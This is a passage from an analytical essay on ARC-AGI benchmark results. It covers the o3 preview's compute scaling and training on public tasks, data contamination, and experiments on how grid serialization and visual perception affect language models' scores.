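| Error rate | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

The larger run used roughly 172 times the computation and scored 11.8 points higher. That is about 7.4 doublings of computation, for an average gain of about 1.6 points per doubling.

That gain looks small because scores near the top of a scale have little room to rise, but the extra computation cut the error rate roughly in half. On the 400 public tasks, the error rate also fell by about half, from 17.2% to 8.5%, as the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5%. The gain there was only 1.2 points per doubling of computation, so a halving of errors describes both results better than a fixed number of points per doubling. With only two settings, we can't tell how the error rate would change between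 or beyond them.

OpenAI used the extra computation in the larger run to make many more attempts at each task, not longer ones. The model used about 335,000 tokens per task in the smaller run and 57 million in the larger one, but each attempt, or sample, averaged about 56,000 tokens in both. The larger run took only about ten times as long, so many of these attempts must have run in parallel.

The 11.8 points are the part of o3's score that we can most safely attribute to test-time compute. The much bigger step from o1's 35% to the preview's 75.7% is harder to explain. Even with 6 samples, the preview used about fifteen times as many tokens as o1 at high effort, which is almost four doublings. If each doubling added 1.6 points, as in the preview's own test, the extra tokens would account for only 6 of the 41 points. If each added nearly 9 points, as it did for o1 between low and high effort,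 they would account for about 35. Neither rate necessarily applies to this step, and the range is too wide to determine whether better training or more computation produced most of the gain.

Dollar figures for this test are uncertain because ARC Prize had to guess a price for a model that nobody could buy. Its current table mostly uses $80 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's later o3-pro. On that basis, the two semi-private runs cost $2,680 and $456,000. The larger run solved roughly twelve more tasks, at an extra cost of about $38,000 each, whereas Chollet says a person could be paid about $5 to solve one.

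Older copies of the report use other prices. An early version of ARC Prize's figures put the smaller run on the public tasks at $6,677. The current table lists $66,772 for the same run, or about $600 per million tokens, so this row apparently still uses an older price. At $80 per million, the run would cost about $8,900. Token counts are a better basis for comparison because they don't depend on the price.

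Halving the error rate again would cost nearly $800,000 per task if it took another 172-fold increase, but later progress didn't come from increases of that kind. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, The Decoder noted that the o3 preview still held the highest score by a wide margin. Three months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per task, and its Deep Think version scored 87.5%, according to a forum comment titled *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched the preview's smaller run at about a fiftieth of the price. Cheaper tokens may explain part of that saving, but companies probably didn't reach these scores by drawing ever more samples. More effort also made no difference to Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.5% at both settings in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

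### What the result meant

For proponents of scaling, the preview overcame a supposed limit of language models. Sceptics had said for years that these models could not solve such puzzles, and then one did, after more training on reasoning and with more computation to answer. Interconnects remarked that as late as June 2024 the prevailing view was still that ARC would be extremely hard to solve. Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers behind *PotARCin*, suggested in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that one might call the year's results "the bitter lesson of ARC". The phrase alludes to an essay by Sutton, who argued that the best route to general AI is to rely on data and computation rather than build human knowledge into the system.

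Chollet was just as impressed but drew the opposite conclusion. In ARC Prize's report, he calls the result a "genuine breakthrough" and says that o3 can adapt to tasks it has never encountered. But he also says that GPT-4 could not have reached such scores with any amount of additional computation. He thinks GPT-4 had plenty of reusable programs but, unlike the o-series models, could not recombine them into new ones.

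He suggests that o3 does this by searching through many chains of thought, each in effect a program written in ordinary language, with a second model probably evaluating which are promising. He compares this to AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned board games by exploring possible sequences of moves. In the mirror puzzle, one candidate program might be "reverse each row" and another "turn the grid upside down". The search would drop the second once it failed to fit an example.

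This differs in two ways from the program search that Chollet had recommended. A computer can check a Python program by running it on the examples, but a program in ordinary language needs a model to carry it out and judge it, and that judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems. Chollet also believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned without human examples. DeepSeek soon showed with R1-Zero, which scored 14%, that a reasoning model can be trained without such chains of thought.

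Chollet says his account of o3 is speculation. The token counts would be the same if o3 wrote 1,024 separate solutions of similar length and submitted the most common answer, without the kind of search he describes. If o3 worked that way, his statement that its success "proves that architecture is everything" would be hard to defend, because the new elements would be training and repetition. Each chain of reasoning might still contain a search, so whether to call o3 a new architecture or a better-trained language model is partly a question of terminology.

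His claim about GPT-4 is easier to assess. Greenblatt scored 43% with GPT-4o by generating about 2,000 candidate programs per task, so extra computation and a good procedure could considerably raise the score of a model without reasoning training. Nobody has shown that such a model could have reached 87.5%.

Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of programs, much as OpenAI had reported for o1 on mathematics problems. Proponents of scaling like such curves because they suggest further gains are possible. But a smooth curve is not evidence that a system has understood anything, because blind search, as ARC Prize points out, follows a similar curve and would eventually beat the benchmark if it could try over 100 million programs per task.

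ARC Prize's diagnosis of the models changed along with their scores, which counts somewhat against its theory. In September 2024, it described o1 as still fitting a curve to familiar examples. By December, Chollet said that the o series had fixed the basic limitation of language models. This wasn't a complete reversal, because ARC Prize had already granted in September that intermediate steps let a model combine what it has learned. But the change adds to the doubt about whether any score could count against the theory.

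### Practice on ARC tasks

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 of 400 tasks, and gave no further details. When ARC Prize published the result, it had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much it had helped.

Chollet allows such practice, and he published the training tasks to teach solvers the format and the background knowledge. ARC Prize compares them to the symbols a pupil must learn before doing algebra. The evaluation tasks use different rules, so o3 could not have solved them by recalling answers. Still, the practice makes the result weaker evidence for the training claim, which is about problems a model has not practised. It also makes the comparison with GPT-4o less fair, though GPT-4o's training data may well have included the public tasks from the web.

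If the preview had memorized the public evaluation tasks, it should have scored much higher on those than on the semi-private ones. In the larger run the difference was 4 points, the same as for GPT-4o and less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 7. The two sets may not be equally hard, but there is no sign that leaked answers explain the preview's score.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored much lower, 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort it failed to return seven of the 100 answers, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Even with all seven right, it would have scored only 60%. At high effort it answered just 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, but ARC Prize considered that figure unrepresentative because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first.

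Any of several differences could have lowered the score. OpenAI said that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC. It also confirmed that this was a different model, with less test-time compute, image input and extra tuning for use as a product.

The lower score is in some ways better evidence for the training claim than the 87.5%. The model that earned it was not deliberately trained on ARC, but scored five times as high as GPT-4.5 and well above the roughly 30% where ARC Prize saw systems with a single chain of thought level off. ARC Prize said that neither bigger base models nor ordinary chains of thought easily explained this result. The evidence is imperfect because ARC Prize thought the model had probably been exposed to some ARC material indirectly.

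Later models had almost certainly seen ARC data. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report testing Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained only grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which is ARC's colour code. They conclude that the model had seen a lot of ARC data, though they can't say whether Google intended this or how much it raised the score.

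Chollet and colleagues call the problem knowledge overfitting. An unpublished test set protects against memorized answers, but less so if its tasks closely resemble public ones and a model has learned from many of those. They still say that reasoning models have some fluid intelligence and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from what they know. But they argue that the models reason well only in fields their training data covers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

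The human scores make that contrast look too sharp. On the public tasks, members of ARC Prize's test panel averaged 64.2%, while two people who tried the fully private set scored 97% and 98%. The sets differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but familiarity with such puzzles may be one reason people's scores vary so much. A proponent of scaling could also say that a model that learns from public puzzles and then solves unpublished ones has generalized, which is all anyone asks of a student. That argument works for ARC-AGI-1, but it doesn't show how the same model would do on a kind of puzzle it had never practised.

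### Scores and causes

By November 2026, at least ten entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ARC Prize's list had scored exactly 98.5%. The most likely reason for the identical scores is that one or two tasks are faulty or ambiguous, though the list doesn't show which tasks the models missed. The benchmark can no longer rank the best models or show whether they have improved at abstraction since reaching that score.

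The record shows that systems built on language models can solve unpublished puzzles of this kind, which rules out the strongest version of the sceptical view. It is much weaker evidence about why they now can. Measuring the effect of one factor requires two models that differ only in that factor. The record includes such comparisons for test-time compute, with o1 at three levels of effort and the o3 preview at two sample counts. It has none for size, reasoning training or practice on ARC, because companies change several of these at once and don't disclose their training data. GPT-4o and the o3 preview, for example, differ in reasoning training, practice and computation, and perhaps in size and general training data. We also can't tell from GPT-4o's 5% score whether it failed to find the rules or failed to read the grids.

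For the missing comparison on o3, OpenAI would test three versions of the preview's base model at equal numbers of tokens: the original without reasoning training, a copy given reasoning training without any ARC tasks, and a copy given the same training with them. Outsiders can't run this test because they have neither the base model nor the training data.

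## Serialization experiments: the same puzzle written in different ways

People outside OpenAI can't retrain o3, but they can change how the puzzles are written. If a model fails a puzzle in one layout and solves it in another, it was capable of working out the rule. Researchers have run such tests since 2023, mostly on models that are now obsolete, but the results still help to show how much of the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores came from better handling of the grids.

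### Distance, tokens and small slips

Vertical neighbours are up to 60 tokens apart in ARC's widest grids, because each row has 30 digits, usually with a separator such as a comma or a space after each. A full 30×30 answer therefore takes about 1,800 tokens. Both figures come from a post by anokas, who noticed that o3 sometimes had the right idea but then skipped a row or returned a grid of the wrong size.

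The separators matter too. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* that some tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, join neighbouring digits when nothing separates them. "8686" may then reach the model as two tokens for 86, which hides any rule about single digits. They blame this for many models' near-zero scores on an early copy of ARC printed without spaces.

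One wrong cell makes an answer wrong, so small error rates add up. If every cell has the same independent chance of being right, the chance of a perfect grid is that probability raised to the power of the number of cells. At 99.9% accuracy per cell, the chance is about 90% for a 100-cell answer (0.999^100) and about 41% for a 900-cell answer (0.999^900). The table also has a column for 235 cells, the average answer size in the public evaluation tasks according to *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of how people do on the puzzles.

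| Accuracy per cell | 100 cells | 235 cells | 900 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 79% | 41% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 91% |

A model that always knew the rule could therefore go from almost no large grids to most of them just by copying more carefully.

Real errors are not independent, though, and average accuracy per cell can mislead. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports on a small network trained on synthetic grid puzzles. The network got 72% of the cells right on synthetic puzzles and 89% on ARC-AGI-2, but it got 2.3% of whole grids right on the synthetic puzzles and only 0.3% on ARC-AGI-2. One likely reason is that a solver can get most cells right on many tasks by copying the input unchanged.

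Some evidence also suggests that slips were not the main problem for chat models in 2024. LeGris and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers on 150 tasks. Only about 10% had the wrong dimensions. In the rest, roughly 19% of cells were wrong on average, or about 45 cells in a grid of 235. A model that knew the rule and made one slip per thousand cells would usually miss only one or two cells in a wrong answer. A wrong rule is the simpler explanation for errors this large, although misplacing a whole row could also spoil many cells at once.

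### Rows, columns and lists of objects

Yudong Xu and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran the first detailed tests of how a puzzle's layout affects performance, using GPT-4, in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. They chose 50 easy tasks that ARGA, a search program with only 15 operations, had already solved. GPT-4 solved 5 of them when the grids were written as bare digits and 11 when vertical bars separated the digits. Its best result was 13, with colour words in place of digits and two worked examples in the prompt.

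They then rotated tasks with clearly horizontal or vertical shapes by 90 degrees. This hardly changes the puzzle for a person, but in the text a vertical bar is spread over several lines. The results below cover three kinds of task, and each result is based on 50 tasks. For the object lists, ARGA first grouped the coloured cells into objects, and GPT-4 received a description of each object instead of the grid.

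| Kind of task | Grid text, horizontal | Grid text, vertical | Object list, horizontal | Object list, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

The filling tasks are the best evidence for the handicap explanation. GPT-4 got 46 right, but only 1 when the shapes were turned. With the object list, it got 49 of the turned versions right.

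Xu and colleagues also wrote one-dimensional puzzles, which have a single row of cells. This helped less than one might expect. GPT-4 solved 33 of 50 when the rule was to move a block by one cell, but only 12 of 50 when the rule was to move it by three. Distance between rows can't explain the low score, since there was only one row. Given the same puzzles as lists of objects, GPT-4 solved 50 and 49 respectively. A list that gives each object's position turns "move three cells" into adding three to a number, a kind of problem language models have been trained on extensively.

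On the original 50 tasks, GPT-4 solved 13 from grid text and 23 from the object lists. Its explanations gave correct reasoning for only 3 of the 13 tasks solved from grid text, compared with 20 of the 23 solved from object lists.

However, ARGA contributed to these results. It can group cells into objects in several ways, and Xu and colleagues used the grouping that ARGA selected as best for solving each task. Deciding what counts as an object is often a large part of solving the puzzle, so they credit the results to GPT-4 and ARGA together. The gain was also much smaller across all 400 public training tasks than on the chosen 50. On the full set, object lists raised GPT-4's score from 81 to 97, or from about 20% to 24%. Chollet had expected a more readable layout to help little, and he was nearly right about GPT-4 on the full set.

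Similar results still appear and are just as hard to interpret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a test of how well a model understood scenes from ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 3 out of 28 when given a flat list of cells, and 25 when given a briefing with computed relations and guesses about each object's role.

A less intrusive method is to change the direction in which the grid is read. If the text goes column by column, vertical neighbours are close together and horizontal ones are far apart. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) gave models each task in its original form, transposed (rows and columns swapped) and rotated by 90 degrees, with one guess at each version. GPT-4 solved 59 of the 400 training tasks from the original alone and 85 with all three guesses. On the harder evaluation tasks, it went from 15 to 32. Meta's LLaMA-65B went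 from 18 to 37 on the training tasks. But three guesses at the original would also have helped, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the change of direction.

The method is still in use. *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge* (2026) describes a system that typically makes 40 to 80 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions of each task, because a rule that is hard to see in one version may be obvious in another.

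### Grid size and the threshold argument

anokas is the pen name of Mikel Bober-Irizar, who made size the centre of his explanation in December 2024, a few days after OpenAI announced o3. anokas sorted the public tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids and compared how often successive models solved them. Even the older models did well on the smallest tasks. Models before o3 struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 coped up to perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, between the two limits.

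Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of 100 tasks have fewer than 500 cells, 65 have between 500 and 4,000, and 10 have more. A model finds the rule in 80% of the tasks it can read and fails all the others. If it can read tasks of up to 500 cells, it scores 20, and if it can read tasks of up to 4,000, it scores 72. The score more than triples although the model is no better at finding rules. Because of this threshold effect, anokas thinks ARC may overstate o3's gain.

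anokas found no fall in human success as the grids got larger, which suggests that large puzzles don't also have harder rules. He used the results of LeGris and colleagues, who had 1,729 people attempt the 800 public tasks, with about ten people on each task. LeGris and colleagues had also measured the correlation between success and the size of the answer, which was practically zero on the evaluation tasks (−0.02) and weak on the training tasks (−0.16). o3 did better than the average person in the study on small tasks and worse on the largest.

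The comparison with people is imperfect because the participants didn't have to write out every cell. Their editor let them copy the whole input grid into the answer, paste a selection, or recolour a connected area with one click. A large answer therefore took them little extra work, while a model has to produce each cell in turn. The human results are good evidence that large puzzles don't have harder rules, but weak evidence that size wouldn't affect people who had to type 900 digits.

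The more direct test enlarged each puzzle without changing its rule. anokas duplicated every row and column, so each cell became a 2×2 block and the puzzle looked the same on a screen. He started with 57 tasks that ARC Prize had recorded as solved by o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. o1-mini solved 39 of them on a first new attempt, and it solved 8 of those 39 after he enlarged them.

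The 8 should be compared with a number somewhat below 39, since o1-mini had just failed to repeat 18 of its 57 earlier successes. Luck alone would hardly bring the number down to 8, but slips in writing could. If o1-mini's only failures were independent slips, its success rate on grids with four times as many cells would be its normal rate to the fourth power. Taking 39 out of 57 as the normal rate, that gives about 22%, close to the observed 21% (8 out of 39). The close match is partly chance, because the tasks were not all equally hard for o1-mini, but it means that slips could explain the result even if o1-mini never failed to find the rule.

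Enlarging the grid also lengthens the computation. A model that checks a rule cell by cell has four times as many cells to check, and it may run out of room or lose track even if it reads every digit correctly. The test therefore shows that larger grids hurt o1-mini's performance, but not whether it fails at reading the grid, working through it or writing the answer.

GPT-4o's failures at moving and copying shapes were probably not caused by difficulty writing out the grids. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, built tasks that each used a single operation. GPT-4o solved 98% of those that changed a shape's colour and 96% of those that filled its inside, but only 13% of those that moved it and 15% of those that copied it to another place. Unless the colour tasks had much smaller grids, careless writing doesn't explain the failures at moving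 shapes, because GPT-4o wrote the grids for the colour tasks almost perfectly. Changing a shape's colour or filling it leaves it in place, so the model could reproduce the text and change some digits. Smaller grids raised its score to 28% on moving and 34% on copying, but it still failed most of these very simple tasks.

The best current models have largely overcome this limit, at least on ARC-AGI-1. A model that scores 98.5% can't be failing most tasks above a certain size. Since ARC Prize still supplies the grids as text, the models must have become better at handling that text. Further training and more test-time compute could therefore overcome part of what looked like an unfair format in 2024.

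### Comparing the common layouts

Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, separated reading from solving. They asked a model, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe a grid in detail, and scored the description by how accurately it located the important features. They started from 100 and subtracted penalties, so a very bad description could score below zero. These are the averages for the four text layouts over five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles:

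| Layout | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nested brackets with commas, as in ARC's own files | 86 |
| Labelled columns, digits run together | 78 |
| Digits separated by spaces, one line per row | 73 |
| Labelled rows, digits run together | 71 |

The model misplaced dots along whichever axis was unlabelled. It put a green dot in the right row but one column too far right when the rows were labelled, and two dots in the right columns but one row too high when the columns were labelled. Wen and colleagues attribute this to flattening the grid into one-dimensional text. A simpler cause may be that the model could read one coordinate from a label but had to count the other along an unbroken string of digits, which tokenizers tend to split irregularly.

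The ranking is uncertain because it rests on five puzzles and very few runs, and much of the difference between formats comes from the hardest puzzle. One image format, run twice, scored −33 and then 45 on that puzzle, a far larger gap than the 8 points between the two best text layouts. If the ranking holds, the standard bracketed format is already a good choice, and recent models had little to gain from another plain text layout.

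### Symbols in place of digits

The digits in an ARC task are only names for colours. Replacing every 3 with another symbol changes neither the rule nor the distances between cells, so a solver that has grasped the rule should perform just as well.

In 2023, Mirchandani and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, on the 800 public ARC tasks. It solved 85 when the tasks were written with digits. They then replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary, so that an 8 might become the word "falls". The model solved an average of 44 tasks across five of these random substitutions. The team was impressed that it could still solve so many, but the loss of nearly half is just as notable. They also acknowledged that the model might have seen some ARC tasks during training.

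The most informative recent test is a small experiment with GPT-5.2 at medium effort, reported in a later version of *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, and so on, and ran each public evaluation set twice.

| Public evaluation set | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
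|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The average loss was about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 on ARC-AGI-2, where it was a third of the score. Beger and colleagues call the study preliminary. They suggest that models like GPT-5.2 have overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks, so the usual scores overstate how well these models do in a format they haven't been trained on. This fits the earlier sign that Gemini had learned ARC's colour code.

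Practice on ARC may not explain the whole loss. Mirchandani and colleagues tested text-davinci-003 on sequence puzzles that a program had generated for the study, so the model could not have memorized them. Its score still fell from 75% to 58% when they used random tokens. Unfamiliar symbols seem to lower scores by themselves, perhaps because a model has seen far more patterns written in digits. To separate the two causes, someone could write new grid puzzles and give them to GPT-5.2 in both forms. If the loss was as large as on ARC, practice on ARC would be a poor explanation.

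Writing colours as digits can also give a model information that people don't have. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the numerical value of their colours, and removing the first two. This fits the examples, but a person looking at coloured squares would have no reason to put green before yellow. Beger and colleagues found other rules like this, at least one of which happened to produce the right answer. Serialization can therefore hurt a model in some tasks and give it unintended hints in others, and models may do worse with symbols partly because those hints are missing.

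GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when they were written in symbols it had probably never seen used for them. GPT-4o solved 9% of the same public set written in ordinary digits. Most of the improvement between the two models therefore doesn't depend on the digits. This is consistent with the claim that training produces the ability to solve new problems, although practice on the tasks themselves may account for some of the improvement.

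### Whether the format excuses the model

Wu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the effect of size. They argue that if a superficial property of the grid determines whether GPT-4o can move a shape, the model does not understand moving and relies on pattern recognition and memory. On this view, sensitivity to format is a failure of abstraction, because abstracting means ignoring differences that don't matter. For example, a solver that can fill horizontal shapes but not vertical ones has not learned the general concept of filling.

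This is a good argument against crediting GPT-4 with a general rule based on its horizontal results alone, but the results with object lists make it less convincing. The same model filled vertical shapes almost perfectly when it was told where they were, so it lacked a way to pick them out of the text. Similarly, most people read slowly when a page is upside down, but that doesn't mean they don't understand the words. Chollet also counts the idea of an object as background knowledge that a solver should bring to ARC, so supplying objects is arguably fair under his own rules, though supplying the particular grouping that leads to the solution is not.

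Another reply is that a general intelligence should cope with awkward formats. anokas takes this seriously, though he also repeats a remark he heard at a conference, that giving a language model these grids is like asking people to reason in four dimensions. That comparison overstates the models' handicap. A person given a task as a string of digits would probably copy it onto squared paper and then solve it. A model can do something similar in its chain of thought by rewriting the grid column by column or listing the shapes with their coordinates. GPT-4o could do little of this when it answered a simple prompt in a few seconds. Reasoning models can do far more, so anokas expected that presenting tasks in both directions would help them less. If they do rewrite the grids this way, their better reading of the grids is partly a result of reasoning training, and both the handicap explanation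 and the training claim account for that part of the gain.

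## Perception experiments: separating seeing the puzzle from finding the rule

A new layout can raise a model's score without showing whether the model had misread the grid or lost track while working through it. Two studies from late 2025 tried to separate perception from rule-finding more directly in vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. Wang and colleagues split the two tasks into separate stages, while Beger and colleagues asked models to state the rule along with the answer.

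### Describing each picture on its own

Wang and colleagues define perception as recognising the meaningful objects in an image, and reasoning as finding the pattern among those objects. In their first stage, a model describes each image in words without seeing the others. Given the first input grid of a mirror puzzle, it might write that three green cells form an L in the top left corner. It can't write that the shape gets mirrored, because it hasn't seen the output. In the second stage, a model receives all the task's images and their descriptions and works out the answer. Because the first stage prevents the model from comparing images to find the rule, Wang and colleagues credit any gain over an ordinary one-stage test solely to better perception.

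The experiments used three sets of puzzles related to ARC-AGI, but not ARC-AGI itself. Mini-ARC has ARC-like tasks on 5×5 grids. Bongard-LOGO shows one group of drawings that share a concept and another that doesn't, and the model has to decide which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, objects appear next to a board that lights up or stays dark. The model has to predict what the board will do with new combinations of objects, or answer that there isn't enough evidence to tell.

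| Test | Model | Success with images only | Success with its own descriptions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The gains are similar in percentage points but mean different things. The Mini-ARC percentages are consistent with GPT-4o solving 12 and then 30 of 149 puzzles, so it still failed about four-fifths of them. On Bongard-LOGO, random guessing would score 50%. The meaning of the ACRE result depends on how success is counted. If each three-option question is scored separately, guessing would get 33%, and LLaVA-1.5 only rose from below chance to about chance. If the model had to answer all four questions in a task correctly, guessing would almost never succeed, and the gain is real.

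The most convincing result comes from having GPT-4o describe the ACRE images while LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model, did the reasoning. LLaVA-1.5's success rate rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o achieved alone. Only the descriptions had changed, so they must have produced the 48-point gain. Most of the gap between the two models on this test was therefore due to perception.

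However, in every ACRE task the solver has to work out which objects light up the board. LLaVA-1.5 could do this by elimination once it had an accurate list of what was in each picture, but it never had to discover an unfamiliar kind of rule. Mini-ARC does require that, but Wang and colleagues didn't pair a weak reasoner with a strong describer on it.

It is also doubtful that the gains in the table come only from better perception. A model that first describes every image writes far more before it answers, and extra writing can also help with reasoning. The description instructions also directed the model towards features that people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes, which could help it work out what the rule might involve. As of December 2025, the study had no control for either effect. A suitable control would have the model write equally long notes in a single stage, with the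 same advice about what to look for.

### Which step failed

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and classified the errors by hand. They divided each task into four steps: reading the examples, finding the rule, reading the test image and applying the rule. They attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, and concluded that about 80% of failures came from perception. The table gives their counts, with the number of correct answers calculated by subtraction. The last column, also calculated from their counts, shows how often the model got the rule wrong when it had read the examples correctly.

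| Test and condition | Tasks | Misread examples | Wrong rule | Misread test image | Misapplied rule | Correct | Wrong rule, if examples read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 50 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 33% |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 50 | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 13 | 32% |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 100 | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 62 | 7% |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 100 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 73 | 13% |
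| ACRE, images only | 50 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 29% |
| ACRE, with own descriptions | 50 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 18 | 25% |
| ACRE, with GPT-4o's descriptions | 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 18% |

Attributing each failure to the earliest step that went wrong exaggerates the share caused by perception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misreads the examples in 80% of tasks and, independently, can't find the rule in 80%. It fails 96% of the tasks. The method attributes 80 of those 96 percentage points to perception and 16 to reasoning. Perception is therefore counted as the cause of 83% of failures, even though the model is equally bad at both steps.

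The effect appears in real data from Bongard-LOGO. When GPT-4o was given descriptions, it read the examples correctly in 15 more tasks, but the number of tasks in which it got the rule wrong rose from 5 to 12. Misreadings had probably been hiding some reasoning failures. Lucky guesses hide others, because a model with the wrong rule still has about an even chance of putting a drawing in the right group.

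The last column of the table is a fairer measure, and on Mini-ARC it partly supports Wang and colleagues. GPT-4o was no better at finding rules after it had described the images, so the gain seems to come from reading them better. Perception was also the greater weakness. At the rates in the table, perfect rule-finding would have raised GPT-4o's success from 12% to only about 18%, while perfect reading would have raised it to between 50% and 60%.

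Even so, perfect reading would have prevented only about half of the failures, although 39 of the 44 were classified by hand as misreading. This estimate is based on 50 tasks and assumes that the tasks GPT-4o misread had rules no harder than the tasks it read correctly. But it is more informative than the headline figure of 80%, because it accounts for tasks that GPT-4o would have failed anyway.

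Another problem is that some of what Wang and colleagues classify as perception errors could just as well count as abstraction errors. If a model sees every cell correctly but treats two touching shapes as one object, they would presumably call that a perception error. Yet the right way to divide a grid into objects often depends on the rule, so a solver may have to try several groupings before one fits all the examples to one rule, and trying them is part of finding the rule.

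*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) also attributes the failures of vision-language models on visual IQ puzzles mainly to perception.

### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

Beger and colleagues left the puzzles whole and varied how the models received them. Their study first appeared in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*. It uses ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in ARC's format that its designers meant to be easy for people. ConceptARC has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

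The main models were o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since overtaken by newer models. Each model received every puzzle once as rows of digits and once as images, and had to return an answer grid and a sentence or two stating the rule. In some runs the models could also write and run Python code. The human results come from an earlier experiment by Arseny Moskvichev and colleagues, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that produced an exactly correct grid, with the three main models set to medium reasoning effort.

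| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| People | – | – | 73 | – |

The rules were the same in both formats, so o3's fall from 77% on text to 6% on images can't mean that it was unable to find most of them. More thinking didn't help with images, as o3 scored 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium. Python did help, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to recover the cells. It made almost no difference with text, where there was no image to decode. These results are what one would expect if perception was the main obstacle.

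An earlier paper, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), responded to the complaint that people get pictures while models get text. It reports that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did much worse on ConceptARC than the text-only version, and treats this as further evidence that machines are far behind people in abstract reasoning. The o3 result suggests that this inference was unsafe, since a model can fail almost every puzzle in one format and solve most of them in another.

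Some of the gap between text and image scores may come from training on ConceptARC's tasks, which have been public since 2023. If the tasks were in the models' training data, they were probably there as digits, which would have raised scores on text more than on images. Mondorf and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested averaged 54% on the original tasks but only 31% on new ones built around the same 16 concepts, though the new tasks may simply be harder.

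### Rules found and answers missed

The stated rules show how much of the loss came before a model found the rule and how much came after. Beger's team compared each rule with the one ConceptARC's designers had in mind. They called it intended if the two matched, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. When four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed about 85% of the time on average.

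For the runs with Python, the next table shows right answers and intended rules as percentages of all 480 test grids. The intended-rule figures for text combine the team's separate results for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right answers, text | Intended rules, text | Right answers, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
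| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Gemini stated the rule for nearly a quarter of the grids, four times as often as it produced the right one. Its answers alone would suggest that it understood almost nothing. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's image tasks, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Typically, a model got the size of the grid wrong, placed an object slightly off, or confused the numbers that stand for colours.

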